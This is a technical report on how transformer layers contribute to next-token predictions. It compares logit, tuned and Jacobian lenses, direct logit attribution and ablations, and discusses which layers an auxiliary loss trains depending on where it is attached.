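# Which Transformer Layers Produce the Next-Token Prediction, and Where to Place Auxiliary Losses

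## How a transformer produces a next-token prediction and what an auxiliary loss changes

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. The text passes through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and 96 in GPT-3, a large model OpenAI introduced in 2020. The model computes its prediction from the output of the last layer.

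How much each layer contributes to that prediction is partly a practical question, because engineers sometimes train a model on a second objective, called an auxiliary loss, alongside next-token prediction. They often compute this loss from a layer partway up the model and have to choose which one. One argument is that the prediction takes shape in the late layers, so the auxiliary loss belongs there. Whether that follows depends on what "takes shape" means and on which weights a loss at a given layer can change.

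### From text to probabilities

The model first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 models, and can have tens of thousands in large models. From then on, the model holds one vector per token position, called the hidden state. In this report, h_0 is the hidden state before the first layer, h_k is the hidden state after layer k, and L is the number of layers.

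Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of their hidden states, and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. The heads exclude later positions because those contain the token to be predicted. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce a wider vector, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width.

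Neither sublayer replaces the hidden state. Each one adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of small transformers around this running sum, which they call the residual stream. The vector that one sublayer adds is its write. With a_j for the attention write of layer j and m_j for its feed-forward write, the stream after layer k is

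h_k = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_k + m_k)

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the same sum for pre-norm models. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A pre-norm model normalises the copy of the stream that a sublayer takes as input and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Some early transformers instead normalised the stream after each sublayer. The plain sum does not hold for them, because every normalisation rescales everything written to the stream before it. Current models consistently normalise first, according to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

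After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes it, takes the stream after the last layer and converts it into scores. There is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · Norm(h_0 + sum of all writes)

Each token's row in W_U is its read-out direction. The further the normalised state points along that direction, the higher the token's logit.

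The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing and only differences between logits matter. If two tokens A and B hold nearly all the probability, and d is the logit of A minus the logit of B, then

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is −ln p(correct token) averaged over all positions in the training text. The gradient of this loss (its derivative with respect to each weight) determines how the weights are adjusted. The derivative with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the correct token and p for any other, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Because the final state is a sum that includes every layer's write, the gradient reaches each write directly, as well as through later layers that used it. The ordinary next-token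 loss therefore already trains every layer from 1 to L, and an auxiliary loss adds to that gradient.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

Saying that a layer "makes" the prediction can mean that the answer can be decoded there, that the layer contributes directly to the answer's logit, or that the prediction fails without the layer. These properties are measured separately and can belong to different layers of the same model.

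Decoding converts an intermediate hidden state h_k into a next-token prediction. The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding directly to h_k. Researchers also train small decoders for this purpose. The result depends on the decoder. Predictions tend to become readable late with the logit lens, but Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, recovered the final token earlier with a trained decoder. Because h_k is the sum of everything up to layer k, decoding it doesn't isolate layer k's contribution. And as Ferrando and colleagues warn about trained decoders in general, high accuracy is evidence that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

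The direct contribution of a layer is the part of a token's final logit that comes straight from that layer's write. It is computed by dividing the write by the scale factor of the final normalisation, applying the learned gain, and taking the dot product with the token's read-out direction. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the scale factor is fixed at its value from the actual run, the logit is linear in the writes, so the direct contributions of all the layers, plus that of h_0, add up exactly to the logit. A contribution can be negative, and it doesn't include the write's effect on later layers.

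Testing whether a layer is necessary for a prediction requires an intervention, called an ablation. A researcher replaces what the layer adds to the residual stream, either with zeros or with what it adds on some other text, then recomputes all later layers and measures how far the answer's logit falls. This captures the layer's indirect effects through later layers, which its direct contribution misses. There are many such indirect routes because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, the residual stream lets any component influence any later one, adjacent or not. The choice of replacement also matters because zeros can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, which may account for some of the drop in the logit.

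McGrath and colleagues compared direct contributions with ablations in a 32-layer model of 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The two measures disagreed in most layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects, even though those layers contributed almost nothing directly. In the very late layers, nearly all of the effect was direct, as one would expect with so few layers after them. These results cover only one model and one kind of prompt, but the formula already allows the two measures to differ. A small ablation effect is also ambiguous, because later layers in this model partly compensated for ablated attention layers.

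### A toy example

Suppose a three-layer model without normalisation predicts token A, and token B is the only other candidate. A's logit minus B's is 0 at the embedding, and the layers add 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0 to it in order.

| Layer | Adds to the difference | Running difference | Probability of A | Share of the final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 4% |
| 2 | +0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 16% |
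| 3 | +2.0 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 80% |

Measured by direct contribution, the prediction comes mainly from layer 3, which supplies 80% of the final difference. If we record only the leading token at each layer, the answer appears at layer 1, because A is ahead from that layer onwards, though only barely at first. If we require a confident answer, such as a probability above 0.9, it appears at layer 3. The 80% figure also depends on the unit. In probability, layer 3 takes A from 0.62 to 0.92, which is about 71% of the total rise from 0.5.

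If layer 1 is deleted and layers 2 and 3 still write exactly what they wrote before, the difference drops to 2.4 and A's probability stays at 0.92. But layer 3 reads the stream and may be using what layer 1 put there. For example, layer 1 might mark which of two people the sentence is about, in a direction of the stream that the unembedding mostly ignores, and layer 3 might turn that mark into a name. Without the mark, layer 3 might write nothing towards either name, which would leave a difference of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. Or it might default to the other name and write −1.0, which would leave a difference of −0.6, a probability of 0.35 and the wrong answer. Deleting layer 3 itself leaves a difference of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so A is still the prediction. If layer 3 does default to the other name, then deleting layer 1 changes the answer and deleting layer 3 doesn't, even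 though layer 1 makes only 4% of the direct contribution.

Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in two-layer attention-only models. Given a text of the form "A B … A", a head in the second layer, which they call an induction head, predicts B. It attends to an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. It can find that position only because a head in the first layer has already written, at each position, which token came just before. Elhage and colleagues describe the induction heads as "totally reliant" on that earlier head. The copying depends on what the earlier head wrote at the position of the first B, but that write contributes nothing directly to the final prediction, because a write at one position has no direct path to the logits at another.

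Adding normalisation back to the toy example changes only the intermediate probabilities. The shares remain 4, 16 and 80% because the final normalisation divides every write by the same number. The intermediate probabilities change because the logit lens normalises h_1 and h_2 by their own sizes. If h_2 is half as large as h_3, the difference decoded from h_2 is twice as large as it would be if h_2 were scaled by the size of h_3.

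### Which weights an auxiliary loss trains

An auxiliary loss is a second term in the training objective. When it depends on the hidden state after layer k, the attachment layer, the total is

L_total = L_next-token + λ · L_aux(h_k)

where λ sets how heavily the second term counts. L_aux usually includes a small network of its own, the auxiliary head, which turns h_k into whatever the loss needs, such as a guess at a label.

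The chain rule settles which weights the new term can train. Let θ_j stand for the weights of layer j. The hidden state h_k depends on the embeddings and on θ_1 to θ_k. It does not depend on the weights of any higher layer, so for every j above k the derivative of L_aux with respect to θ_j is zero. For j up to k it is

∂L_aux/∂θ_j = (∂L_aux/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂θ_j)

Here h_k covers all positions at once, because attention lets a loss at one position depend on states at earlier ones. Each layer adds to the stream, so the middle factor is a product of terms of the form (I + J_i), one for each layer i between j and k, where I is the identity matrix and J_i is the derivative of what layer i adds with respect to its input. Expanding the product gives one term that is just I, so part of the signal reaches layer j without passing through the layers in between.

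The gradient of an auxiliary loss at layer k thus reaches the embeddings, layers 1 to k and the auxiliary head, but not the layers above k. In a 32-layer model, a loss attached at layer 4 trains layers 1 to 4, while one attached at layer 28 trains layers 1 to 28. Moving the loss to a later layer therefore adds to the layers it trains without removing any.

Layers that share weights are an exception. If the auxiliary head is the model's own unembedding, the auxiliary loss also changes W_U, which the final prediction depends on. It also changes W_U in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

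A stop-gradient can limit which layers an auxiliary loss trains. It passes a value forward unchanged but sets its derivative to zero in the backward pass. With a stop-gradient between h_k and the auxiliary head, the loss trains only the head, so it measures h_k without changing the layers that produce it. To train layer k but not the layers below it, one can run layer k a second time on a stopped copy of h_(k−1) and compute the auxiliary loss from the result. The second run is needed because a stop-gradient in the main stream would also prevent the next-token loss from training the lower layers. A stop-gradient also matters when a loss pulls h_k towards the state of a later layer. Without one on that later state, the loss also trains layers after k.

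A regulariser is an auxiliary loss that penalises some property of the weights or hidden states, such as the squared length of h_k, rather than predicting a label. The gradient of a penalty on the hidden states at layer k reaches the layers derived above. If the penalty is on the weights, as in weight decay, its gradient reaches only the weights included in the penalty.

Layers 1 to k now receive two gradients, and these may agree or conflict. Call them g_next and g_aux, both taken over the weights of those layers. A small step of plain gradient descent lowers the next-token loss in proportion to

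|g_next|² + λ · (g_next · g_aux)

The auxiliary loss speeds up next-token learning for that step if the dot product is positive and slows it if the dot product is negative. In the negative case, a large enough λ makes the next-token loss go up. The expression does not show whether a high or a low k is better. The sign depends on the task and the state of training, so deciding where to place the loss requires experiments.

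The layers above k get no gradient from L_aux, but they still change because the next-token loss trains them on the altered input they now receive. In the toy model, an auxiliary loss at layer 1 might push that layer to add +1.5 to the difference in favour of A, instead of +0.1. A decoder at layer 1 would then give A a probability of 0.82. If the old final probability of 0.92 was well calibrated, the next-token loss will push the later layers to compensate, which layer 3 can do by adding +0.6 instead of +2.0. The auxiliary loss has then changed layer 1 as intended, but the final difference is still 2.5 and the model's predictions are the same as before.

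Later layers can also cancel a write by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons in ordinary models do something like this to remove what other layers have written to the stream. The number of layers that can make such corrections depends on k. A loss at layer 4 of 32 has 28 layers after it, while a loss at layer 32 is followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding.

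A lower auxiliary loss is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts better, so experiments also need a measure taken at the output. The usual one is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text split into the same tokens. Another common test is LAMBADA, a set of 10,022 passages from novels, 5,153 of them for testing. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) selected passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In more than 80% of the passages, that word also appears earlier, so a model that gets worse at recalling words from much earlier in the text can lose accuracy on LAMBADA while its perplexity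 hardly changes.

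## What can be read from each layer about the next token

Decoding takes less compute than other ways of studying where a prediction forms, since it needs only one run of the model. Researchers mainly use three decoders, called lenses, whose results differ most in the early layers.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens, which skips every layer after k:

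p_k = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_k))

nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The top token was sometimes nonsense in the first few layers, then a word of roughly the right kind, then something close to the final answer, often long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers decoded to "oreceptor" and later ones to the correct "oregressive".

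Some predictions became readable much later. In one test, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice, and the model had to copy "plasma" the second time. The word became the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the input already contained the earlier phrase.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. A network could rotate its hidden state at every layer and still compute the same output, but its intermediate states would then decode to meaningless tokens. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer adds to the residual stream, which makes it easy to learn to keep the same coordinates, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

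These pressures have a limited effect. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that hidden-state statistics differ more between layers that are further apart, and that logit-lens readouts favour some tokens and are unreliable in early layers. The logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

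### The tuned lens and the early layers

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It applies a learned affine correction before the unembedding, with a separate matrix A_k and vector b_k for each layer:

p_k = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_k h_k + b_k))

The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts A_k and b_k to bring p_k close to the model's final distribution p_L, by minimising the average over many positions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

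KL(p_L ‖ p_k) = Σ_v p_L(v) · ln(p_L(v) / p_k(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The target is what the model will predict, whether or not that turns out to be the true next token.

The two lenses give contradictory results for early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) decoded the layers of four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. With the tuned lens, the top prediction after layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer model, was one of the ten most frequent tokens for more than 75% of passages. Those ten tokens made up only 33% of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early-layer predictions instead.

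The tuned lens's training objective accounts for much of this difference. If h_k held no information about the next token, the tuned lens could do no better than output the average of the model's final predictions everywhere, because that is the fixed distribution with the lowest average KL divergence. The top token in that average is a very frequent one. The logit lens is not trained to match the final predictions, and early hidden states point in directions that have little to do with the unembedding, so the logit lens's top token is largely arbitrary in early layers. That token is usually rare because most of the vocabulary is rare. Gupta and colleagues explain the logit-lens result the same way.

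One account describes the early layers as making statistical guesses, which later layers refine. But a tuned lens gives similar output whether an early layer has made a guess or the lens has too little information to predict the next token. The logit lens doesn't show "the" at the early layers, as it would if they had written "the" into the residual stream in the form that the unembedding reads. The safer interpretation is that a linear decoder often can't extract enough information from an early hidden state to improve on token frequencies.

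Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens was biased. Averaged over passages, it gave each token about the same probability in early layers as the model did at the end. This is weak evidence against bias, because the training objective pushes the averages to match even when the hidden state holds no information. In a more informative check, they retrained the lens with the loss on "the" cut to a thousandth, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers of Pythia-6.9B. So, at least for "the", the result doesn't come simply from frequent tokens dominating the lens's training loss.

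About 60–80% of the top tokens decoded from early layers differed from the top token at the last layer. In Pythia-6.9B, this was true of almost 80% of the tokens decoded after layer 1 that were among the ten most frequent, and nearly 100% of those outside the thousand most frequent.

### Which tokens become readable early

Gupta and colleagues then recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked each model's final prediction top. For ordinary text, they sorted the predicted tokens by part of speech, with 100,000 passages per category. For factual recall, they used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and kept only those the model answered correctly. Both models in the table have 32 layers, and the figures are approximate averages.

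| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the", "a") | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | layer 20 | layer 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | layer 15 | layer 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | layer 25 | layer 25 |

Later tokens of a factual answer appeared at earlier layers than the first token. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. This makes sense because "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the input.

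The determiner result partly follows from how the tuned lens works. If the lens ranks "the" first whenever it has little information, then "the" will often rank first in early layers when it is also the final answer. Counting only the first appearance makes this problem worse, since the token may later lose first place. Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded when each token reached a given rank and stayed there, and the ordering was similar. (With the logit lens instead of the tuned lens, the layer from which the final token stays first is the commit layer.) Token frequency is a less likely explanation for the order within a factual answer.

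The evidence for the gap between one-token and longer answers is weaker. The gap disappeared on prompts that the models answered wrongly, although the later tokens of two-token answers still appeared sooner than the first. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong answer takes less work. The comparison also uses different facts for one-token and longer answers, and it included only 409 prompts for the first token of three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B.

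### Whether harder predictions take more layers

Nouns and determiners differ in many ways besides difficulty. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty directly by changing how many family relationships the model had to combine. They generated short stories in which each sentence states one relationship, with up to ten relationships per story, and asked the model to complete a final sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is one of 14 words, including "daughter" and "nephew". They ran 100 stories of each length through pretrained GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

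They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each hidden state had come to a form the model could output, and a trained correction would have obscured that.

In every model, a layer about two-thirds of the way up decoded to family words with high probability. This is earlier than one might expect from the logit lens, but the test is lenient because it counts probability on any of the 14 words, all of which are plausible given the story's format. Curth and colleagues connect this depth with the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed for transformers in 2024, in which early layers assemble words and features before candidate predictions form.

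In most of the smaller models, accuracy at finding the correct word began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In the largest ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for the short stories. This is some evidence that harder predictions use more layers, but only in some models and on one artificial task.

As a partly independent check, the researchers changed one relationship in a story, which changed the model's answer, then copied a single hidden state from the original run into the altered one. If copying the state at the changed word restored the original answer, later layers must still have been reading from that position. If copying the state at the last position restored that answer, the information had already arrived there. With longer stories, models generally began combining information across positions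 at an earlier layer and used more layers to do it. The tests used about 30 stories per setting and excluded stories where the change did not alter the model's answer.

Fine-tuning on the task strengthened the pattern, but how much depended on the method. GPT-2 and Pythia models whose fine-tuning preserved their general language ability used more of their early layers to combine information, but did not reach plausible answers any sooner on easy stories. Models fine-tuned with fewer constraints also used more of their early layers this way, and they reached plausible answers sooner on those stories.

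Earlier studies by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues found no such link between difficulty and depth, but they averaged over every token in longer answers, and many of those tokens may be easy to predict once the answer has begun. Curth and colleagues avoided this by allowing only one-token answers. The results from three-token facts suggest that this choice matters, because the tokens of a single answer can differ in depth by 15 layers.

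The family stories also show that the readout does not always improve with depth, because a late layer can change the output a great deal without making it more accurate. In almost all the models, the probability on family words fell again in the final layers and the distribution became more spread out. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-link stories at intermediate layers but dropped to 10% at the last, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues partly attribute this to the prompts, which lacked the chat format used in the model's training. More generally, they suggest that the final layers may correct overconfidence.

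### Three phases of depth

Lombardo and colleagues looked for boundaries between early, middle and late processing in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a tuned lens for every layer and studied the lens's matrix as well as its output. They wrote the correction as

A_k = I + C_k

so that C_k = 0 gives back the logit lens, apart from the added vector b_k. A singular value decomposition of C_k picks out the directions in the hidden state that the lens corrects most strongly. The researchers kept the strongest 5, 10 or 15% of these directions and measured how well they lined up between one layer and the next, on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

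The alignment rose over the early layers, stayed roughly level, and then fell. The two bends in this curve mark the boundaries between three phases.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Extra layers in this phase per layer added to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.8% | 0.11 (Qwen2.5), 0.26 (OLMo2) |
| Middle | 59.0% | 0.89 (Qwen2.5), 0.62 (OLMo2) |
| Late | 21.2% | 0.00 (Qwen2.5), 0.11 (OLMo2) |

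The last column matters for any rule that defines "late" as a fraction of the stack. A late phase six layers wide would take up a quarter of a 24-layer model but only 9% of a 64-layer one. If these measurements hold up, the last quarter of a deep model includes many middle-phase layers.

The decoded predictions changed along with the geometry. After layer 1, the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first at about 20% of positions according to the paper's introduction, but at 28–33% according to its detailed results. The figure rose to about 56% in the middle phase. With the logit lens, it was about 1% in the early phase, 3–10% in the middle and 30–50% in the late phase.

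The tuned lens's figure for layer 1 is less impressive than it may seem, because the hidden state starts out as the embedding of the current token and a trained lens can learn which token usually follows it. For example, "Los" is often enough to predict "Angeles". Lombardo and colleagues interpret the early phase as the model placing several candidates in the stream at once, but a table of common word pairs would also get some positions right and list other plausible candidates. Their results don't distinguish between this interpretation and simple word-pair statistics.

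In the late phase, the writes grew up to ten times larger and, in most models, concentrated on fewer directions. The feed-forward writes were larger than the attention writes. The paper concludes that the late layers convert the leading candidate into a form the unembedding can read, which fits the sharp improvement in logit lens predictions.

The three-way split is less certain than the trend. The procedure searches for one bend in each half of the stack, so it returns three phases for any curve that rises and falls, including a smooth one. The boundaries moved little when the researchers kept more or fewer directions, but that doesn't test the assumption that each half has one bend. The alignment could also fall near the end without a new phase, because the lens has less to correct as hidden states approach their final form, and the strongest directions of a small correction may be less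 stable. Lombardo and colleagues call their account of what each phase does correlational, since they did not intervene on the models.

### The Jacobian lens and the last layers

Both lenses so far decode a hidden state only into a next-token prediction. A hidden state can also hold information that the model will use several tokens later, or that it uses in an intermediate step and never outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to find this information.

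It starts from a derivative. A small change to the hidden state at layer k and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state, both at t and, through attention, at later positions t'. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(k,t) describes that shift to first order. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to obtain one matrix per layer:

J_k = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(k,t)

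p_k = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_k h_k))

The Jacobian lens gives a token a high score if hidden states like the one being read tend to make the model produce that token, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that setting the lens's matrix J_k to the identity gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens, unlike the tuned lens, is not fitted to the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because, on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

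In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, and it counted to five. At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the final few layers, which the paper calls the "motor" regime, the readout switched to the token the model was about to produce. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts were mostly uninterpretable.

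Part of that late switch is built into the method. No layers remain after the last one, so J_L is the identity and the lens must return the model's actual prediction there. The lateness of the switch is still informative, because if the middle layers held little besides an increasingly accurate next-token prediction, the lens should show that token well before the final few layers.

Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens is more sensitive to directions in which a small disturbance grows through the later layers and has a consistent effect across positions. Something the model uses only briefly, or differently in each context, may therefore be hard to see with the lens. The paper tests the theory on a toy transformer and an exact statistical predictor, both predicting sequences from a simple random process. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026)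 find in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that effects on the near future dominate the lens's average. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, without extensions, the lens misses concepts that take several tokens to name, because it returns single tokens.

### A grammar with a known best prediction

Nobody knows how well an ideal predictor would do on natural text, so a poor readout at layer 10 may reflect a poor decoder or a hard sentence. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sentence begins as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. Each of those expands in the same way, and three rounds produce a string of 8 to 27 visible tokens. The vocabulary has eight tokens, and the model's only task is to predict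 the last token from all the earlier ones.

The inside–outside algorithm, a standard parsing method, computes the best possible prediction. It first builds up from the tokens to possible hidden symbols (the inside pass), then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out wrong analyses (the outside pass). Running it with only some of the grammar's rules gives the best prediction a model could make if it had learned only those rules.

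The test sentences always branch in threes. Parley's formulas give a perplexity of about 3.4 for a predictor that uses only the previous two tokens and can't tell double from triple branching. Knowing that the final branch is triple lowers the perplexity to 2. Using two levels of the grammar lowers it to about 1.4, and using all three lowers it to about 1.3. During training, the models' loss fell in steps that matched these stages.

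Parley trained a separate linear decoder on the hidden states after each layer to predict the true last token, without using the model's unembedding. When all the training sentences branched in threes, the decoder after layer k of a three-layer model reached the lowest loss possible with k levels of the grammar's rules.

Mixed branching changed this because the model now had to work out how each sentence divided before it could use the rules. In 6-layer and 12-layer models, decoders could recover the most abstract hidden symbol from the middle layer onwards. The prediction of the last token then improved steadily through the second half of the stack and reached the best possible value only near the end. Early in training, when the models used only the last few tokens, the prediction stopped improving after the first few layers. So the prediction came to form later in the stack as the models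 learned a harder computation.

What can be read depends on the token position as well as the layer. The abstract symbol was readable at an earlier token, where the part of the sentence it describes ends, but the prediction had to appear at the last position. A decoder applied only to the last position will miss any information that attention has not yet moved there. GPT-2's late copying of "plasma" may be another example, since nostalgebraist found signs that the model preserved the word at its first occurrence.

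The 12-layer model showed no visible advantage in training over the 6-layer one, and refinement took up the second half of both. In Lombardo and colleagues' models, by contrast, the late phase spanned roughly the same number of layers as depth grew. But the two measurements are not equivalent, because a trained decoder can detect a prediction before it is in the form the unembedding uses. The second half of Parley's models may therefore correspond to both the middle and late phases that Lombardo and colleagues found. Parley's models also had an easier task in one respect, because they were trained to predict only the last token. An ordinary language model must predict at every position while also storing information there for later use.

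### Information the model may not use

A lens can accurately show what a hidden state contains and still mislead readers about how the model works. In the toy model of the previous section, layer 1 marked which of two people a sentence was about, and layer 3 turned the mark into a name. The logit lens would show no trace of the mark at layer 1, because the mark doesn't affect the unembedding's output. A tuned lens could learn to translate the mark into the name, so it would show the name at layer 1. It would show the same name even if layer 3 did not use the mark and obtained the name some other way.

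Hidden states carry plenty of information that the answer doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained probes on the tuned-lens scores of just two answer tokens, "yes" and "no", across all layers. Those scores retained much of the information in the full hidden states, including details that weren't in the question.

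An intervention can test whether a readout reflects what the model does. Gupta and colleagues ran one on Pythia-6.9B, using multiple-choice questions answered A, B, C or D and film-review questions answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens suggested that the model moved the permitted answers near the top of its token ranking in the first half of its layers and chose between them in later layers. They copied the hidden state from a review question into the same layer during a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it beyond a certain layer.

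The switch came close to where the tuned lens had placed the boundary, as it did in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B the lens placed the boundary too late, after the model's behaviour had already changed. The researchers' rule required every top-ranked token to be a permitted answer, but the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among the top answers to the review questions.

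## Which layers write the answer to the output

Direct logit attribution measures how much each layer adds by itself, which decoding can't do. It divides a token's final logit into the direct contributions of the sublayers.

### How direct logit attribution works

The researcher runs the model once and records every write at the position where the prediction appears, along with s, the scale factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. With s held at that value, as in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), each write w_i can go through the rest of the output step by itself:

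c_i(v) = u_v · (γ ⊙ w_i) / s

Here u_v is the read-out direction of token v, γ is the learned gain, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. LayerNorm, the older variant that GPT-2 uses, divides by the standard deviation of the entries instead of their root mean square. It also subtracts their mean, which we can do for each write separately. The terms c_i(v) for h_0 and all the writes sum to the logit of v, apart from a constant if the normalisation has a bias.

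The same formula works on parts of a write. An attention write is the sum of what its heads write. A feed-forward write is the sum of what its neurons write. The neurons are the entries of the wide middle vector, and each one adds its activation multiplied by a fixed output vector.

Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, researchers often attribute the difference between two tokens' logits to model components. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) uses prompts that Gemma-2 can complete by copying either of two phrases, and divides the logit difference between them among the model's 208 attention heads, eight in each of 26 layers. Researchers can also compare v with the average token by subtracting the average read-out direction from u_v.

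### The layer profile of a 12-layer model

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a detailed profile. Oskin trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture but no bias terms. Each has 12 layers, 768-dimensional hidden states, and 125 million parameters, about 40 million of them in the embeddings. The token embedding matrix also serves as the unembedding.

Oskin trained the model nine times, changing only the random seed, with each run making one pass over OpenWebText, about 8.9 billion tokens. Five runs gave usable models, which averaged a perplexity of 19.2 and 26.6% accuracy on LAMBADA. The other four ended with perplexities between 21.6 and 39.5, and Oskin left them out of the averages. The findings therefore describe successful runs at one small model size on one corpus.

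With the logit lens, the average commit layer was 9.2. Oskin numbers the layers from 0 to 11, so this is just past the tenth of the twelve. The commit layer varied widely between positions. At 39% of positions, the final token moved into first place and stayed there only at the last layer, while at about 16% it had done so before the last four layers. The commit layer also depends only on which token ranks first, not on the size of its lead. If two tokens are almost tied after eleven layers and the twelfth narrowly reverses their order, the position still counts as committing at the last layer.

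Attribution, which measures how much each layer adds, also showed the largest contributions near the end of the stack. The last few feed-forward layers contributed almost all of the final token's logit, and the final one supplied about a third. Attention and the token embedding contributed almost nothing directly.

Oskin also passed each write through the final normalisation and unembedding, which gives one number per token, and measured the angle between those numbers and the model's final logits. A smaller angle means closer agreement. At 90°, the write is, on balance, neither aligned with the final prediction nor opposed to it.

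| Average angle to the final logits | Attention writes | Feed-forward writes |
|---|---|---|
| Second to eighth layer | 84.9° | 84.5° |
| Last four layers | about 82° | 64° |

Even the final feed-forward write was about 55° from the answer, so most of it went towards other tokens. The sum can still line up with the answer if the parts that favour the answer add up and the rest cancel. For example, four writes of length 1, each at 55°, have parts along the answer that add up to 4 × 0.57, or about 2.3. If the remaining parts pointed in random directions, their sum would be about 2 × 0.82, or 1.6, long, and the total would be roughly 35° from the answer. Oskin found that the leftover parts shrank to 0.18 times the random level by the final write, which in this example would bring the total to about 7°. To the extent that the final logits are the reference, some of this cancellation is automatic,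 because they are the sum of the writes and would include anything that failed to cancel.

Despite this result, attention is still necessary, because nothing else brings in information from other positions. Oskin explains the result by proposing that averaging predictions across positions would blur them. The preprint tests this idea by rotating attention's value vectors towards the read-out.

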